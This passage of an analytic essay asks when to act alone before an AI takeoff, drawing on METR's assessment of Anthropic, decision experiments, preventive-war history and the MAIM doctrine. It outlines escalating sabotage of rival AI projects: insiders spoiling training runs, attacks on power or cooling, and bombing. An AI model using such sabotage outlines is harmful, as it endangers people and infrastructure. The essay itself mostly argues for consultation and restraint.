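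Revenue is easier to follow from outside, but it is ambiguous evidence of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth speeds up even if neither company grows any faster than before.

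Much of the evidence is still secret. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

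An outsider who waits may therefore hear a trusted verdict without seeing the evidence behind it. An insider can see more, but the additional evidence may not settle much. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. Even if an employee leaked all of it, experts might disagree about what it showed.

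### What a warning is worth

Even when the deadline is short, a reliable warning makes waiting safer. An actor can prepare, start consulting others, and go ahead at once if warned that the window is about to close. They lose the opportunity only if the window closes with no warning, or with too little warning to act on.

In the earlier formula, the act gains *a* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *b*, and consulting others reveals which it would be. Let *w* be the probability that, if the window is going to close during the consultation, a usable sign comes first. An actor who sees the sign has to rely on their own estimate, just as if they had acted at the start. The break-even closing risk then becomes

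*h\** = (1 − *p*)*b* / [*pa* − *w*(*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*)].

The table shows the result when the possible gain and loss are equal. The last column assumes a median of three months until the window closes.

| Chance of a usable sign | Break-even risk if 60% sure | Break-even risk if 90% sure | Longest worthwhile consultation if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 11% | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 4 weeks |
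| 80% | 91% | 38% | 9 weeks |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | no limit |

Two people who expect takeoff on the same date can therefore have very different amounts of time to consult others. Someone who expects no warning has two weeks, while someone who sees an 80% chance of a usable warning sign has nine weeks.

These figures leave out false alarms, which would make the actor go ahead before the consultation had finished. A sign that appears half the time whether or not the window is closing is useless, so the limit for someone who is 90% sure falls back to 11%. In 2026 AI produced startling results nearly every month, so "another impressive model" would be a very poor sign. "The company has stopped using human researchers on its next model" would be much better, but only people inside the company would see it.

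An Anthropic engineer might reasonably put the chance of seeing a usable warning sign before takeoff at 80%, while a member of the public might put it near zero. The engineer then has more reason to wait, even though insiders are often the most alarmed. Requiring companies to promptly report such signs to an independent body would give outsiders some of the same advantage.

News about when takeoff will happen still doesn't show whether the act would help. METR's assessment persuaded many people that they had less time, but it gave them no evidence about whether wrecking a data centre would slow AI down or whether China would join a pause.

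Some news does change what an act would achieve. Suppose that in September 2026 an employee had considered leaking that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which would have meant losing their job and perhaps being sued. By early November METR had published the main finding with Anthropic's permission, and outsiders were more likely to believe METR than an anonymous leaker. The employee could still have leaked the redacted evidence, but most of the original reason for leaking was gone, and the evidence might also have helped other companies go faster.

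## Experiments and historical cases on judging a closing chance

An employee who might leak test results, or a government that might attack a rival's project, has to judge how quickly the chance to act is disappearing and what would be lost by missing it. Economists and psychologists have tested how well people make such judgments, and found that subjects often acted too early when an opportunity could vanish at any moment and waited too long when acting meant causing some harm themselves. Someone who fears an imminent takeoff and is considering a drastic act faces both conditions.

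### Investing too early

*Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) turned the problem that McDonald and Siegel had solved into a computer game. Each player watched the value of an investment move randomly, with an upward trend. The player could pay a fixed cost to collect the current value or wait for a higher one, but the opportunity might disappear at any instant. The best policy is again to invest only once the value exceeds the cost by a certain margin.

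According to an earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, 69 people played 80 rounds each. When the best policy was to wait for only a small margin over the cost, they invested at close to the right moment. When it was to wait for a larger margin, they invested too early on average and came close to the best policy only in the last 20 rounds. They learned both from missing opportunities and from investing too soon, but on average they reacted more strongly to missed opportunities.

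The players also responded too little to differences in how likely the opportunity was to disappear. If people do the same with takeoff, those who think it is far away will consult others too briefly, and those who think it is weeks away will consult for too long.

The same economists then added rivals in *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008; final version published in 2010). In it, 72 students played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, then ten more alone. In the groups, whoever invested first took the whole profit. Each player had a cost between 50 and 80 points and did not know the others' costs. The opportunity had an even chance of disappearing within about 20 seconds in one version of the game and within about 46 seconds in the other.

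Players in groups typically invested when the value reached 66 or 67. This was close to the theoretical optimum, because a player who held out for more would usually have lost everything to a rival. Players on their own typically waited until the value reached about 80 in the faster version and 87 in the slower one, which was still too early. A lone player with a cost of 65 should have waited for about 98 in the faster version and 117 in the slower one.

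Lone players in the earlier game had become more patient with practice, but players in the groups began by holding out for a profit of 7 or 8 points and then accepted about 0.1 to 0.2 points less each round. Holding out for 7.5 points every round would have earned them the most against the way the others actually played, so competition gradually made them a little too hasty, though this reduced their earnings very little.

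An employee who wants alarming results published, no matter who publishes them, is more like the lone player than the player with rivals. On this evidence, that employee is more likely to move too soon than one with rivals.

One result seems to favor people who act first. The player with the lowest cost in each group, who had the most to gain from investing, won about 80% of the time, and the player with the highest cost won less than 5% of the time. But the players knew their own costs exactly, whereas people subject to the unilateralist's curse have to guess what an act is worth.

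### Deadlines that distract from the payoff

A deadline can attract people even when meeting it gains them nothing. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) describes five experiments on this. In one, according to ScienceAlert, 124 people chose between two similar writing tasks, one with a reward of three chocolates and the other with a reward of five. When neither task was urgent, almost everyone chose the one with five. The researchers told another group that they had ten minutes to finish the three-chocolate task and 24 hours to finish the other, and 31% of that group chose the smaller reward.

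The marketing newsletter Why We Buy puts the share without a deadline at 13%, so the deadline apparently changed the choice of about one person in six. People who felt busy were more likely to choose the urgent task. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the effect shrank when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs. Someone who feels that takeoff leaves no time could likewise write down what the act would achieve before thinking about the date.

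The stakes were a few chocolates, and most people still chose the larger reward. LSE's *Shoppers under pressure shun time-limited offers* describes an experiment in which people chose from a series of prices, some of which they had to accept at once or lose. Shoppers under time pressure tended to avoid these expiring offers, even though fear of regret could have pushed them to accept.

Hurrying may impair people's judgment more than it makes them bold. In *Under Pressure*, a brain-imaging study of 14 people, subjects accepted or refused a series of gambles. When hurried, they accepted 17% of the gambles that would lose money on average, up from 13%, and 68% of those that would make money, down from 76%. Their overall willingness to take risks didn't change, but they were worse at telling good gambles from bad ones. The study was very small and the decisions took about two seconds, so it is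 weak evidence about people who have a week to decide. If the pattern also holds for them, urgency would lead them to take more harmful actions and fewer useful ones.

A distant deadline can lead people to put something off until they miss the chance. Berman (2016) describes a study by Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy, who gave people gift certificates for a bakery. Fewer than 10% of people used a certificate valid for two months, while more than 30% used one valid for two weeks. Those who missed out mostly agreed that they had kept thinking they could do it later. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint about donors who were always going to give next year. But it is a reason for people who decide to wait to set an early date for deciding, not a reason to act today.

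### Reluctance to cause harm

Most people find it worse to cause harm than to allow it, even when allowing it does more damage. Psychologists call this omission bias. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarizes a 1990 experiment in which Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron demonstrated it. They asked people to imagine that a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would remove that danger but might itself be fatal. People who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Most people wanted a much safer one. Those who were reluctant would accept about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, and some would accept none.

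If people judge drastic action over AI in the same way, they will weigh the harm it might do about twice as heavily as the harm it might prevent. If the two harms were equally large, they would act only if they were at least 67% sure that acting would help, rather than the 50% that would be enough if they weighed both harms equally.

In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, people were even less willing to vaccinate when told that the vaccine endangered only a particular group of children and that no test could identify them. The child's overall risk was the same, and waiting would not have revealed whether the child was in that group. Similarly, people might put off a decision about AI because they know that a company has secret evidence, even if they have no prospect of seeing it.

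Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, looked for omission bias in real decisions by sending questionnaires to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. KVNF (2015) reports that parents who objected to the vaccine would accept an average of only 2.4 deaths in 10,000 from the imaginary flu vaccine. But parents who already distrusted vaccines may not have believed the figures they were given. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether studies like these show a preference for inaction at all.

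The bias also shrank sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that the children the vaccine killed would have died of flu anyway. Someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everybody is in a similar position. They may feel little of the usual reluctance to hurt the victims of a drastic act, because they believe those people are doomed anyway. If that belief is wrong, the reluctance would have been useful.

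### Major changes decided by a coin

Steven Levitt, an economist, found signs that people are too slow to change their lives. For *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020), he set up a website where people tossed a virtual coin to settle decisions they could not make. They tossed it 22,511 times, on questions from growing a beard to quitting a job or ending a relationship. He asked them two and six months later what they had done and how happy they were.

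Chance alone determined who got heads, so the two groups can be compared fairly. On major decisions, people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. Six months later, they were about a quarter of a point happier on a ten-point scale than those who got tails. If the whole difference came from people whose decision the coin altered, making the change raised their happiness by about 2.15 points on average (95% confidence interval roughly 0.9 to 3.4). There was no clear effect at two months.

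People who are truly torn between two choices should on average end up equally happy with either. The participants did better by changing, which suggests they had been too cautious. But they were mostly fans of Levitt's popular work who liked the idea of settling a dilemma with a coin, and many never answered the later surveys. The estimates for single questions are also very imprecise, including the estimated gain of 5.2 points on the ten-point scale from quitting a job.

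The result may not apply to people who are about to take a drastic step. Levitt's participants were undecided, whereas the person who acts alone is usually the most convinced of everyone who could act. Participants could also reverse many of their decisions. Someone who regrets quitting a job can look for another, and people had time to adjust before the six-month survey.

Widespread caution weakens the unilateralist's curse but does not prevent it. Suppose five people can each take a drastic action whose value is −1. If half of all people would never take such an action, whatever they thought of it, the chance that at least one of the five acts falls from 58% to 34%. The people who might still act are the least reluctant, so the average person's omission bias is a poor guide to theirs.

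### From paid games to one very large choice

Players in the investment games knew the rules, had dozens of tries and earned about $20. Someone facing takeoff has one try, doesn't know the odds and can't find out from anyone, and has no later round in which to learn whether they moved too soon. They are therefore most like a player in the early rounds, when lone players did worst. But people usually think harder about a choice that could ruin their lives than about one worth a few cents.

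A more serious difference is that players in the games couldn't do any damage. The software did not let them invest when the value was below their cost, so the worst result of haste was a smaller profit. The games therefore show that people undervalue waiting when acting is sure to bring at least some gain, but not how people behave when acting might cause a disaster. The vaccine studies suggest that many people would hesitate too much in that case. None of the experiments combined a deadline and a risk of causing great harm in one decision, so nobody knows whether haste or hesitation would usually be the larger error.

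### Preventive war against the Soviet Union and China

Governments have faced decisions much closer in scale to those about AI takeoff, such as whether to start a preventive war. Historians call a war preventive when a state starts it because it expects to be in a weaker position later. This differs from preemption, where a state attacks because it thinks the enemy is about to attack.

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and some people wanted it to use that advantage while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and the mathematician John von Neumann favored an attack. Calls for war continued after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to "compel cooperation for peace", and the government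 disowned his speech. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

These men were right that the American nuclear monopoly would soon end. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest, but the Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949.

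But the attack might not have worked. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not force a surrender or seriously hinder the Soviet army's advance into western Europe. Missing the chance also did less harm than Russell and von Neumann feared, because the two countries deterred each other for the next four decades. In the terms of the break-even formula, the two men were right about the closing risk but probably overestimated the gain from acting.

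*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how the United States considered the question again when China was building a bomb. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a nuclear-armed China, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese program. Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what a Chinese bomb would change and concluded that it would not justify an attack that brought great political harm and military risk. On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

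Here the Americans used the time they had to consult a rival government and their own analysts, and the answers counted against striking China's nuclear program. China did not become the reckless nuclear power Kennedy had feared, and President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. China's first nuclear test also did not end the chance to attack as clearly as people had expected. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites.

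### The attack on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed Iraq would use to make plutonium for bombs. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had two reasons to hurry. Once the reactor was running, bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin also faced an election at the end of June and feared that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would never order the attack.

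Even with those deadlines, Begin did not act alone. His cabinet had approved the attack by 10 votes to 6 the previous October, more than seven months before it took place. The heads of the Mossad and of military intelligence were among those who opposed the attack. Israel was still able to strike after this debate.

People still dispute whether the attack helped. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Dick Cheney, US defense secretary during the war that followed, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making the Americans' job easier. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disagrees in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources. She argues that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, partly because French technicians and international inspectors were watching it, and that Iraq's earlier interest in a bomb had lacked direction. After the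 attack, Saddam Hussein began a determined secret program to enrich uranium. Khidir Hamza, who worked on Iraq's nuclear program, said it grew from 400 people to 7,000, though other former Iraqi scientists have questioned his reliability.

By 1991 Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb, and it took a war and years of inspections to end the program. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Israel's attack replaced a visible danger with a hidden one. That need not always happen. Syria does not seem to have started again after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, but it was poorer than Iraq had been and soon had a civil war to fight.

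### How rarely states strike first

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He classed only three as preemptive, meaning that they were driven by fear of an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's war with its neighbors in 1967.

One reason is that attacking first is politically damaging. On the morning of October 6, 1973, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours. She refused her chief of staff's request for a preemptive air strike because she thought the country would need American help and would not get it if Israel attacked first.

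The count of three preemptive wars out of 67 doesn't show how often leaders who feared an attack chose to strike, and it leaves out wars that states began only because they feared a slower decline. The First World War, one of the three and among the worst wars in history, involved both fears. In the spring of 1914 the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was arguing that Germany should fight soon, because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Germany went to war that summer and lost about two million soldiers and its monarchy.

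### When delay was costly

The best-known example on the other side is from March 7, 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a German border region that the Treaty of Versailles barred them from entering. France had the stronger army but did not want to act without Britain. The French foreign minister went to London, but British ministers would not support a military response, and the German troops stayed. Hitler later told his interpreter that he would have had to withdraw if the French had marched in.

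This is very close to what people who refuse to consult others fear. A cautious partner said no, and a chance to stop Hitler easily never came back. Historians disagree about how easy it would have been, since the French generals had no plan for a quick, limited operation and said they would have to mobilize first. France was also seeking help more than information. Its government had little doubt about what Germany had done, so by the reasoning behind the break-even formula, the trip to London was worth little as a way to learn whether to act.

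Covid-19 is a better measured case, because infections were doubling every few days. The UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down on March 16, 2020, a week earlier than the actual date, would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. That figure is a model's estimate, but a week's delay plainly did great harm. A government can end a lockdown after two weeks if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared, so the case supports quick, reversible steps more than it supports sabotage.

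### Hindsight and the worlds that survived

Knowing how these cases ended makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave people a description of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those who were told that the British had won gave it 57%, even though he asked them to judge only from the description. Readers who know what Hitler did later will also find it hard to judge what the French should have believed in March 1936.

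The cases people remember are also a biased sample. The Rhineland became a standard example because a catastrophe followed. Few people remember cases in which a government feared it was losing its last chance to act, did nothing, and came to no harm.

Another problem with the nuclear cases is that nobody would be writing their history if they had gone badly enough. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this the *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If each of three such crises had a one in three chance of destroying civilization, only about 30% of worlds would survive all three, but historians in all of those worlds would find that restraint had worked each time. American restraint in 1949 and 1964 may therefore have been much more dangerous than it now looks.

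A preventive war that destroyed civilization would leave no historians either. Our survival is therefore weak evidence about whether striking or waiting was safer. The cases are more useful as evidence of what people believed at the time, because the archives record those beliefs and this evidence doesn't depend on how the Cold War ended. For example, the CIA expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came, and Israel may have misjudged what Osirak was for.

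### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

The idea of striking before a rival succeeds has returned with AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. They expect the other powers to sabotage the project first, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

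The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to spoil training runs in secret, openly attack the datacenter's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will deter anyone from trying to dominate the others. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear what would trigger each step, build datacenters far from cities, and eventually allow inspections.

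States could avoid being attacked by holding back, as they could under the treaty Yudkowsky wants. But the threat only works if they believe it. Reiter's count and the American decision about China both suggest that governments usually avoid striking first, and a state that expected its rivals not to strike might race anyway. An attack could also have the effect that Braut-Hegghammer describes in Iraq, leading a government that lost a datacenter to build the next one underground and care much more about winning.

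Knowing when to strike may be the hardest part. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a rival's breakthrough or attack over one that had not happened. A nuclear program needs reactors or enrichment plants that satellites can often find, while an advance in AI may be an algorithm that nobody outside the company has seen. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's pace.

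False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to reach superintelligence, and that a state's spies would notice 90% of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when nothing was happening. An alarm would then have only a 32% chance of being true. If five states were watching independently, there would be a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing was happening. Any state that got one could then attack on its own, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse.

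Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine the danger of war in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025). A government has reason to attack only if it expects AI to shift power sharply against it, thinks an attack would prevent this and sees no better alternative. Beliefs about takeoff affect all three conditions. A government that expects a slow takeoff can respond by building its own AI, as the Soviet Union responded to the American bomb by building its own. One that expects a rival to become unbeatable within weeks may think it has no time for that, and its spies would have less time to check whether the expectation was right.
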